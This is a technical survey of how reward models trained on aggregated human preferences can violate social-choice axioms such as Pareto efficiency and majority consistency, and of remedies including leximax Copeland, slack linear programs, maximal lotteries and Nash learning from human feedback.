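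Suppose the voters are two written principles. One compares answers by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The developer counts helpfulness twice, so every comparison has two votes for the more helpful answer and one for the more harmless answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the two scores. Training chooses the two weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over all six pairs of these answers:

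| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliging | 8 | 0 | 0.631 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 0.165 |
| Revised | 6.1 | 6.3 | 0.158 |
| Cautious | 0 | 8 | −0.411 |

The revised answer is more helpful and more harmless than the balanced one, so it gets all three votes, but its reward is lower. The fitted weights are about 0.079 for helpfulness and −0.051 for harmlessness, even though harmlessness has a third of the votes.

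The negative weight comes from the pairs on which the principles disagree. Obliging beats balanced by two votes to one, and balanced beats cautious by the same margin, so the loss is low when the two reward gaps are about equal. But moving from cautious to balanced raises helpfulness by 6 points and lowers harmlessness by 2, while moving from balanced to obliging raises helpfulness by 2 and lowers harmlessness by 6. A weighted sum can make these gaps equal only if losing a point of harmlessness raises the reward as much as gaining a point of helpfulness. The unanimous comparison has little effect on the weights because its two answers differ only slightly.

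If each answer's reward could be fitted independently, the revised and obliging answers would tie for first, about 1.10 above the balanced answer.

### The theorem for linear rewards

Ge and colleagues call the general version of this setting linear social choice. Each answer c has a vector of features x_c, and its reward is the weighted sum

$$r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c\rangle$$

where the vector θ contains the weights. Each voter also ranks the answers by some weighted sum of the same features. The model describes a language model whose last layer turns an embedding, a long list of numbers representing the prompt and answer, into a reward, provided that developers freeze all the layers below.

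The features limit which rankings are possible. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a weighted sum can only rank them in that order or its reverse, so four of the six rankings are impossible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* shows that every ranking is possible if there are at most d + 1 answers with d features each and the feature vectors are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment. Fitting can then give each answer any reward. With two features, a reversal therefore needs at least four answers.

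Ge and colleagues consider rules that choose θ to minimise

$$\sum_{a\neq b} n_{a\succ b}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big)$$

where n_{a≻b} is the number of voters who prefer a to b and ℓ is a nonnegative loss. They prove that every such rule violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency on some profile if ℓ meets two conditions:

- some value of ℓ is below ℓ(0);
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

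The first condition excludes losses for which setting every weight to zero is optimal. The Bradley-Terry loss, ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), meets both conditions, as do the exponential and hinge losses common elsewhere in machine learning.

The theorem holds even when the data is neither sparse nor noisy. It assumes that every voter ranks every answer, all pairs count equally, and a weighted sum can reproduce each voter's ranking exactly. Copying any one voter's ranking would satisfy Pareto efficiency, so the reward class always contains an acceptable solution, but training fails to select it.

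The proof starts with answers at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A larger and a smaller group of voters rank them in opposite orders. The weights that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss lie along (1, 0). Ge and colleagues then place a near-copy beside each answer. The copy of (0, 0) is at (−ε, δε), where ε is small and δ is between 0 and 1. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, but weights close to (1, 0) give it a lower reward.

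*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes a correctable error in the published proof. According to the proof, weights of (1, 1) produce the larger group's ranking, but those weights put the copy below the original. Weights of (δ/2, 1) produce the required ranking, so the theorem stands.

### A length limit and a single voter

Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the cause with a smaller example that has one voter, whose preferences are automatically unanimous, and a limit on the length of θ. Suppose the voter's weights are (0.5, 1) and the reward vector must have length one.

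| Answer | Features | Voter's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.094 |

The voter ranks the answers a, c, b. The reward vector that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is about (0.998, 0.055), which ranks them a, b, c.

A unit vector in the voter's direction would rank all three answers correctly, but its total loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the fitted vector. The difference comes from how far apart the answers are. Answer a is at least one unit from the others, so a vector pointing towards it can reduce the loss on each of its two comparisons from 0.69 to about 0.3. Answers b and c are only 0.14 apart, so even the best unit vector for that pair could only reduce the loss on their comparison from 0.69 to 0.62.

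Hollender and Kraiczy compare the length limit to a budget. Frequent comparisons, and those between answers far apart in feature space, have the most influence on how training allocates it. With a longer vector, the two comparisons with a would already have a loss near zero, so training could correct the third, between b and c. In this example, that happens once the length limit exceeds about 4.3. With no limit, a vector pointing in the voter's direction could grow indefinitely and bring the total loss arbitrarily close to zero.

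### How disagreement limits the reward vector

Standard training need not limit the length of θ, but disagreement among voters has a similar effect to such a limit. The Bradley-Terry loss on a disputed pair is lowest when the reward gap matches the split of votes, and it grows without limit as the gap moves away from that value. On a unanimous pair, widening the gap in the right direction always reduces the loss. When voters disagree on comparisons that together span feature space, θ cannot grow in any direction without a large penalty.

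In the example with two principles, multiplying both weights by ten would make the obliging answer score about 10.4 higher than the cautious one. The single vote for the cautious answer would then add about 10.4 to the loss. The disputed comparisons therefore keep the weights small, and with weights that small, the gap between the balanced and revised answers hardly affects the loss.

The reversed pairs in these constructions are always close together in feature space, so the differences in reward are small. With β = 10 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy would be only about 8% more likely to give the balanced answer than the revised one. This is reassuring if nearby answers are interchangeable, but an embedding might place two medical instructions close together even though they differ by one digit in the dose.

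### Principles as voters

Ge and colleagues wrote about human voters, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that both the linear model and Pareto efficiency are more realistic when the voters are a few principles. Their main example is helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the three principles Anthropic gave its annotators.

Hollender and Kraiczy base part of their case on the linear representation hypothesis, which proposes that language models represent some high-level concepts as directions in their embeddings. If helpfulness is one of these concepts, a weighted sum of features can measure it. They acknowledge that this is a simplifying assumption.

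Unanimity is less likely in larger groups. If 95% of a population prefers one answer and annotators are drawn at random, five of them will all agree 77% of the time, but a hundred will do so less than 1% of the time. Pareto efficiency applies only when voters are unanimous, so it rarely constrains a reward model with a large electorate. Three principles favour the same answer much more often, and when they do, the reward model has no conflict to settle. A developer can defend ranking a more helpful answer below a more harmless one because the principles leave that trade-off open, but this doesn't justify giving a lower reward to an answer that is better on every principle.

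### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible reward function does not remove the problem in general. They keep each voter's reward function linear but let the learned reward be any polynomial in the features up to a fixed degree. For every degree, there is a set of answers on which training violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency. The result holds for any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, such as the Bradley-Terry loss. It needs only two features and three voters, two of whom share a ranking.

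The proof begins with two answers at the same point, which must receive the same reward. Hollender and Kraiczy calculate the best rewards for all the answers under that restriction, then position the other answers so that the polynomial −x − y produces those rewards. They use enough answers that no other polynomial of the permitted degree produces them. They then move one of the two coinciding answers slightly in a direction every voter likes. The polynomial −x − y decreases in that direction, and the new best polynomial must be close to it, so the improved answer gets a lower reward than the one that stayed in place.

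This construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers for polynomials of degree d, which is 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Some dataset causes a violation for any given degree, but the degree must be fixed before the dataset is chosen, because a polynomial of high enough degree could give each distinct answer in a fixed dataset its own reward.

They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every width of two or more units, some dataset and some finite bound on the size of the parameters together make training violate Pareto efficiency. The construction uses 27 answers for a width of 2 and 1,683 for a width of 10, though smaller datasets might also work. The theorem leaves open whether other bounds would avoid the violation.

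Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to networks of any fixed depth and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A proof would show that troublesome datasets exist for those models, but not how often ordinary preference data has their structure.

### Majority labels and leximax Copeland

When each response's reward can be set freely, replacing each pair's votes with a single majority label gives the Copeland rule, which satisfies Pareto efficiency and the majority axioms. Ge and colleagues prove that with linear rewards, using majority labels still satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto efficiency. No rule that uses only the direction of each majority can satisfy Pareto efficiency when its output must come from a weighted sum.

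When the majority preferences form a ranking that no weighted sum can produce, the rule must reverse at least one of them. Ge and colleagues construct a case where every feasible ranking reverses a preference that is unanimous in some profile with the same majority directions. Majority labels don't show which preferences are unanimous, so the rule cannot guarantee that it will preserve them.

Their remedy, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto, adds the missing information. It works as follows:

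1. Consider only rankings that some weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Among the answers that come first in at least one of these rankings, choose the one that wins the most majority contests and put it first.
3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then continue down the ranking.

The rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an answer first if most voters do, and moving the winning answer up on a voter's ballot never makes it lose.

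For the two principles, the rule ranks the answers in the order obliging, revised, balanced, cautious. The revised answer is now above the balanced one. But this is just the ranking by helpfulness, and it would be the same whether helpfulness had 51% of the votes or 99%, so harmlessness has no influence on any of the disputed pairs.

The method also requires more computation and different data. The number of linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints) needed to find the ranking may grow with the square of the number of answers, so 2,000 answers could require about two million. Developers do not need everyone's complete ranking, but they need to know which preferences are unanimous and which answer in each pair the majority prefers. Proving that a preference is unanimous requires data from the whole population, although a sample of voters can be enough to disprove it.

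Ge and colleagues also assume that a weighted sum can reproduce each voter's ranking. If it can't, there may be no ranking that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case the procedure returns nothing.

Other voting rules also lose properties under the linear restriction. The Kemeny rule normally satisfies Pareto efficiency, but Ge and colleagues show that it can violate Pareto efficiency when it must choose the best ranking that a weighted sum can produce. Requiring the rule to respect unanimous preferences fixes this, but it then loses separability, the property that if two separate groups each get the same ranking, the combined group gets it too.

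### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss but change the comparisons. In the linear model, a voter's preference between a and b depends only on the direction of the difference x_a − x_b, but the length of that difference affects how strongly the comparison influences the loss.

One result concerns an idealised dataset in which the differences cover all directions uniformly and have equal lengths. If at least two voters have different directions, and the loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, the fitted reward satisfies Pareto efficiency. The guarantee covers every possible direction, including comparisons that nobody made.

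The proof relies on the data being the same in every direction, which means that a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and the voter's own weights. For a fixed length, a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose that every voter likes a change in the direction x but θ gives it a negative reward. Rotating θ towards x by a suitable amount reduces its angle to every voter's weights. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original θ was not optimal.

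Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that uniform directions are not enough when the lengths vary with direction. A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its own length before calculating the loss. In the example with two principles, this changes the weights to about 1.42 for helpfulness and 0.48 for harmlessness, so the revised answer moves above the balanced one. But if the developer collected only a tenth as many votes on that pair as on each of the others, the harmlessness weight would be negative again and the reversal would return.

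With equal lengths, however, a comparison between two nearly identical answers counts as much as one between two very different answers, although annotators are likely to be least reliable when they can hardly tell the answers apart.

Uniform coverage is harder to achieve. With embeddings of 768 numbers, the difference between two answers can have 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations of positive and negative signs, about 10²³¹, and developers can only compare answers that a language model writes. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest checking for neglected directions, reweighting the comparisons and collecting more data where necessary. They leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

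Pairwise majority consistency fails even in the idealised setting, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable there. If one principle has 51% of the votes and another has 49%, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first principle completely, and a shift of two percentage points would make it follow the other. A fitted reward moves gradually from one principle to the other as the vote shares change.

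Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe Hollender and Kraiczy as showing that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can enforce both Pareto efficiency and majority consistency. The revised version of Hollender and Kraiczy's paper recovers only Pareto efficiency, under the conditions above, and proves that the same conditions do not guarantee majority consistency.

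### Slack for each answer

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* takes the features and comparisons as given and relaxes the reward instead. Each answer in the training data gets a correction, called slack:

$$r(c) = \langle\theta, x_c\rangle + \varepsilon_c$$

A linear program finds the weights and corrections ε_c that satisfy the axioms with the smallest total correction, Σ|ε_c|. For every unanimous pair and every majority pair, the preferred answer's reward must be higher by at least a small margin η. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough majority requirements to break them but keeps every unanimous one. A solution exists for any set of voter rankings because the corrections alone could produce any ranking.

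However, the corrections exist only for answers in the training data. A new answer has no ε_c, so its reward is the weighted sum alone, which the proof of Pareto efficiency does not cover. Minimising the total slack can also produce poor weights. In one example, a single voter ranks four answers whose only feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The weight that needs the least slack is negative and reverses four of the voter's six preferences, while a positive weight would reverse only two.

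A second linear program therefore adds a penalty whenever the weighted sum alone falls short of the margin on a required pair. A larger penalty tends to reduce the number of reversals but increase the slack. This version is a practical way to choose weights for new answers, but it does not guarantee that the weights satisfy either axiom.

### The Habermas Machine experiment

The same paper tests these methods on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. The dataset contains 2,710 elections. In each one, five people ranked four statements written by a language model on a topic for deliberation. Each trial sampled 500 of these elections, giving 2,000 statements. A pretrained sentence encoder turned each question and statement into 768 features.

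The table shows how often the weighted sum alone, without the slack, reversed a preference. Majority pairs here exclude unanimous pairs, and the figures after ± are the reported spread.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% ± 0.53 | 22.71% ± 0.62 | 17.51% ± 0.56 | 2,979 s |
| Least slack | 0.65% ± 0.63 | 1.91% ± 1.37 | 1.59% ± 1.16 | 309 s |
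| Slack with the added penalty | 0.44% ± 0.35 | 1.72% ± 1.21 | 1.39% ± 0.98 | 722 s |

The percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. With six pairs per election, that is roughly 750 unanimous pairs in a trial. The Bradley-Terry reward reversed about 17 of them and the penalised method about 3. Reversals of unanimous preferences therefore occur with real rankings and an ordinary sentence encoder, though they were uncommon here. Most of the penalised method's improvement was on majority pairs.

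The comparison favours the slack methods. They optimise almost exactly what the table measures, and the percentages are for the same elections each method was fitted to. Four statements have three independent differences, so a trial had about 1,500 differences and 768 adjustable weights. A close fit at that ratio is little evidence of how a method would perform on new statements.

The Bradley-Terry fit also ran for at most 100 optimiser steps, so it may have stopped before reaching the minimum. All the methods kept each weight between −1 and 1. This hardly restricts a method that requires a margin of only 0.00001, but it may restrict a Bradley-Terry fit. The one-voter example shows that such a limit alone can cause a reversal.

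Further tests compressed the features before fitting. For 500 elections, the results were as follows, with the uncompressed case in the last row.

| Number of features | Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed: penalised slack | Majority pairs reversed: Bradley-Terry | Majority pairs reversed: penalised slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 31.40% | 28.17% |
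| 200 | 6.70% | 8.44% | 30.20% | 26.61% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 29.69% | 24.73% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 26.35% | 16.12% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 22.71% | 1.72% |

With compressed features, plain Bradley-Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the remedy in every row. A likely reason is that the penalty is the same for five-to-nil and three-to-two preferences, so when the features cannot fit both, nothing in the program favors the unanimous one. The Bradley-Terry loss includes every vote, which gives a unanimous pair more influence than a narrow majority. A developer who cares most about Pareto efficiency could give unanimous pairs a larger penalty, but the experiment did not test that.

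These percentages are not estimates for large reward models. Developers usually train the layers that produce the features along with the final weights, so the model can learn to separate answers that a frozen sentence encoder places together. Such a model also has far more parameters than the 768 weights in this experiment. But it must score answers to a huge range of prompts, including many answers nobody has voted on. To measure how often a large reward model reverses unanimous preferences, researchers would need several judgments on each pair of answers and a test on pairs held out from training.

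### Finer features and visible cycles

With enough features, the fit can choose every reward freely, so richer features seem like the natural fix. Dong and colleagues study what else changes as the features become finer. In their setting, an answer's reward depends only on its representation, so two answers with the same representation get the same reward. That alone can violate Pareto efficiency, because the reward model treats the two answers as tied even if everyone prefers one of them.

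Let p be the share of annotators who prefer one answer to another, and let p̃ be the average of that share over all pairs that have the same two representations. Dong and colleagues measure the excess loss, the amount by which a reward's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of the vote shares, and show that it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

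Here Δr is the difference between the two rewards. The first part, the embedding loss, measures the information lost by merging answers. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining vote shares are from any that a single set of rewards could predict.

Their example is a Condorcet cycle in which red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, each with two-thirds of the vote. If the representation cannot distinguish red from blue, the two must have equal rewards, so the model predicts an even split between them. A finer representation separates all three colours, but no rewards can reproduce the cycle, because the three reward differences around it must add up to zero, while matching the vote shares would require a total of 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

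In this example, the best possible fit has the same excess loss with either representation, about 0.057 per comparison between different colours. That loss is all embedding loss with the coarse representation and all agreement cost with the fine one, so the extra detail reveals the disagreement.

Dong and colleagues proved lower bounds on the two parts that move in opposite directions, the embedding loss and the agreement cost. As the representation becomes finer, the first bound falls or stays the same, and the second rises or stays the same. The bound on the agreement cost depends on how often three randomly chosen answers form a cycle with clear majorities. They tested the tradeoff on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot answers, using pretrained sentence encoders for the real data. As the number of dimensions increased, the embedding loss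 fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

The paper concludes that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one, but the decomposition does not establish this for a fully optimised reward. The paper's theorem assumes that a finer representation keeps every distinction the coarser one made. A reward model using the finer representation can therefore still assign the old rewards, so the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons cannot rise. If the total loss does rise, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete optimisation, limited data or an additional restriction on the rewards. These matter in practice, but they are different from a conflict among the voters.

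Dong and colleagues also examine whether training the representation and the reward together automatically finds a good balance. In their model, each round of training fits both, then shifts the sampled answers towards those with higher rewards. They prove that neither the error from merging answers nor the frequency of cycles necessarily falls from one round to the next. The process can settle only when every answer still being sampled has the same reward, so the reward model no longer ranks them.

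## How the trained policy handles majority cycles

Voters with perfectly consistent rankings can still produce a majority cycle. Suppose people rank three answers to a prompt as follows.

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |
| 40% | C | A | B |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B with 60%. B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 80%.

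No single score can represent these majorities, since r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A) is impossible. With equal numbers of comparisons on each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit still gives C a reward of about 0.27, B 0 and A −0.27, which is the Borda order. These rewards predict that 57% of people prefer C to B and 57% prefer B to A, but in fact 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to B. The fit reverses two of the three majorities, although the ranking B, C, A would reverse only one. With β = 10 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy outputs C about 93% of the time.

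### How likely cycles are

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that when no contest is tied, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. Without cycles or ties, the majorities form a ranking, and any scores in that order agree with them. Training does not always find such scores. The profile of five voters and three colours has no cycle, yet the Bradley-Terry fit puts red above blue when a majority prefers blue.

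For three answers, Liu and colleagues simulated populations by drawing the shares of the six possible rankings uniformly at random. About 6% of these populations had a cycle. For larger numbers of answers they prove results under two assumptions about how labellers form their rankings:

- Under impartial culture, each labeller independently draws a ranking, and all rankings are equally likely.
- Under the Luce model, each answer has a positive weight. A labeller draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on.

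If there are at least three labellers and the Luce weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, the chance of at least one cycle among n answers is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as n grows.

Bounded weights are a strong assumption for language. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, one labeller in eleven prefers the worst answer to the best, which is hard to believe when the worst answer is gibberish. An odd number of labellers with single-peaked preferences would also never produce a majority cycle, however many answers they ranked.

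A cycle among poor answers may do no harm either. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the policy can give the fourth. The existence of a Condorcet winner matters more. Under the same assumptions, they prove that the chance of one also falls to zero as the number of answers n grows, though far more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks like n^(−1/2) with three labellers and n^(−2/3) with five. With three labellers, a hundred times as many answers would cut the chance about tenfold. Their explicit upper bound for the Luce model is also very loose. With three labellers and equal weights, it stays above 1 until there are more than about 10²⁶ answers, so it describes the limit but gives little information about any realistic sample.

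### Maximal lotteries

A policy can respond to a cycle by mixing the answers. The question is then which mixture to use. Germain Kreweras proposed one in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. Let M(a, b) be the majority margin, the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. For the three answers, the margins of the row over the column are:

| | A | B | C |
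|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

Now imagine a game in which two players each choose a lottery over the answers and draw one answer from it. Each player's payoff is the margin of their answer over the opponent's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A maximal lottery p is one that no opponent can beat on average:

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q$$

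It is enough to check opponents who always play the same answer. In the cycle, p must break even against each of them:

- against A, 0.6 p(C) = 0.2 p(B);
- against B, 0.2 p(A) = 0.2 p(C);
- against C, 0.2 p(B) = 0.6 p(A).

So the maximal lottery gives A 20%, B 60% and C 20%. Computer scientists later rediscovered the maximal lottery and called it the von Neumann winner, as Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*.

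B gets three times as much probability as C, even though each is the favourite of 40% of people and more people rank B last than C. The probabilities reflect strategy rather than each answer's popularity. Only A beats B, and an opponent seldom plays A because C beats it by a wide margin, which makes it a risky choice.

The strategic logic can also produce perverse results. Suppose a quarter of the people who rank C, A, B, or 10% of everyone, report A, C, B instead. C's win over A narrows from 80% to 70%, and the lottery becomes A 25%, B 50%, C 25%. C has become more likely because some of its supporters ranked it lower. If their true ranking is still C, A, B, the false report benefits them, because B, their last choice, has lost 10 percentage points and C and A have gained 5 each. Maximal lotteries are therefore open to strategic labelling.

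### Which axioms maximal lotteries satisfy

Maximal lotteries are Condorcet consistent. If one answer beats every other, any lottery that sometimes gives a different answer loses to the Condorcet winner on average, so the maximal lottery always gives the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that when there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery mixes at least three answers.

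Maximal lotteries are Pareto efficient for much the same reason as the Borda count. If everyone prefers a to b, moving b's probability to a would produce a lottery that beats the original, so a maximal lottery never selects b. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite two further properties: voters do not make themselves worse off by taking part, and if two separate groups arrive at the same lottery, the combined group does too.

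They also argue that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense. Under the deletion test, removing an answer with zero probability leaves a maximal lottery unchanged, but removing one with positive probability can change it a great deal. With A present, B is three times as likely as C. Once A is removed, B takes all the probability because it beats C with 60%.

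If someone adds an exact copy of C, the two copies share C's 20% and the other probabilities stay the same. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, an approximate clone can change the lottery however close the approximation is. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. Someone then adds a paraphrase of A that 50.1% prefer to A, while 50.1% prefer B to the paraphrase. The two versions of A differ by only 0.2 percentage points in their results against B, but the three answers now form a cycle with equal margins, so each gets one third and B rises from 0% to 33%. Replacing 50.1% with 50.001% gives the same jump. The weighted loss for clones avoids such jumps by design, but it returns a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle.

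### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a way to train language models that never compresses the comparisons into one score per answer. It has three stages:

1. **Preference model.** Developers train a network that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They can start from a language model prompted to compare answers, then train it on human labels. Because its input is a pair, the network can represent a cycle.
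2. **Game.** Two policies answer the same prompt, and each tries to produce the answer that people prefer. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a person prefers the answer from π. The target is the policy with the best worst case, the one that maximises the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all opponents π′.
3. **Self-play.** The policy being trained plays against an opponent made from its own current or earlier versions. The preference model's estimate serves as the reward.

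The target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, it is also the maximal lottery for each prompt. The margin equals 2P − 1, so the two games differ only in the scale and zero point of their payoffs, which Hollender and Kraiczy note does not affect the equilibrium. Maura-Rivero and colleagues extend the proof to people who are indifferent between two answers, provided they pick one at random. Developers therefore need to randomise the order in which annotators see the answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same equivalence to apply results about maximal lotteries when it studies how much utility these training methods can lose.

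The Borda ranking of red and blue depended on how often green appeared in the sample. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model is essentially unaffected by that frequency, because it estimates each pair's vote share separately. This is true of a network that fits every pair, but in practice a network with limited data will still be more accurate on pairs like those it has often seen.

Self-play that always jumps to the best reply would never settle in a majority cycle, because the best reply to C is B, the best reply to B is A, and the best reply to A is C again. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) instead takes small steps that each improve the policy's win rate against its current version while keeping it close to that version. The policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate proportional to 1/T after T rounds. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, uses an opponent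 that blends the current policy with the initial one. Both methods guarantee that the latest policy converges, whereas many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, which would require storing many copies of a large model.

Developers can also solve the game when a user asks a question, without changing the model's weights. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) draws N answers from the reference policy, uses a preference model to compare them in pairs, and computes the equilibrium over those N answers. Doubling N roughly quadruples the number of comparisons and makes solving the game exactly with a linear program take about eleven times as long, so the paper also gives a self-play method with simple update formulas and the same accuracy guarantee.

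### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both kinds of training on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They used a single prompt, a request for a favourite colour from red, blue and green. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and one person at random. They trained one copy of the model by standard RLHF and another with a self-play algorithm designed to reach the maximal lottery.

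| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five voters, three colours | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The five voters, red and blue only | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three voters in a cycle | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory closely. The three colours have equal Borda scores in the cycle, so the preference for green must have come from chance differences in the sample or in training. The reward model learned these differences, and policy training then amplified them.

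The second comparison is a mild test of independence because blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green, and a maximal lottery gives green no probability. The experiment did not remove a colour with positive probability in the lottery. It also involved three one-word answers to one prompt, so the preference data covered every pair hundreds of times. The experiment shows that self-play can reach the maximal lottery in a real language model, but open-ended text has far more possible answers than any dataset can compare.

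### How the penalty amplifies small majorities

Both kinds of training normally include a penalty for leaving the reference policy. In standard RLHF, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(βr), with β larger when the penalty is weaker. If there are only two answers, and a share p of people prefers a to b, the Bradley-Terry fit reproduces p exactly and the formula becomes

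$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$$

The exponent β is what turns a narrow majority into near-certainty. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy gives the majority's answer this often:

| Majority | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the distortion arises in policy training. The trained policy also inherits bias from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the majority's answer only 10% of the time, training with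 β = 1 on a 60% majority preference raises that to just 14%.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for each answer y, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to e^r, so with two answers it matches the vote shares. They prove that, apart from terms that make little difference, no other bonus of this kind does so. Rewarding the policy for spreading probability over all possible text would encourage nonsense, so in practice they apply the bonus only to text that resembles natural language. Compared with standard RLHF, this reduced the gap between the policy's probabilities and those implied by the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

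A policy that matches the reward model matches people's preferences only if the reward model represents those preferences accurately, which it cannot do in the cycle. The matching policy then chooses C about 43% of the time, B 33% and A 25%, which is still the Borda order.

### Regularised Nash policies

In the Nash version, each player's payoff is its win probability minus τ times its divergence from the reference policy, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. In equilibrium,

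$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi)/\tau\big)$$

Here P(y ≻ π) is the chance that a person prefers y to an answer drawn from the policy. The formula resembles the RLHF formula with a Borda score in place of the reward, but the score compares y with the policy's own output instead of a fixed sample of answers. The next table applies the methods to the A, B, C cycle, starting from equal probabilities.

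| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Regularised Nash, τ = 0.01 | 18.0% | 59.6% | 22.4% |
| Regularised Nash, τ = 0.1 | 17.4% | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 24.8% | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| RLHF, β = 10 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 93.4% |

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares the two families by the axioms they satisfy. It proves that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while the Borda count still fails key axioms when regularised. The paper presents this as a principled reason to prefer Nash-style training to the standard RLHF objective.

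One benefit of regularisation is stability. Ma and colleagues show that a strongly convex regulariser, one whose curvature never drops below a fixed positive level, gives the game exactly one equilibrium and limits how far it can move when the vote shares change slightly. A simple calculation confirms this for the paraphrase that lifted B from 0% to 33%. Suppose the reference policy gives B half the probability and splits the other half evenly between the two versions of A. With τ = 0.1, adding the paraphrase moves B only from 49.8% to 50.0%.

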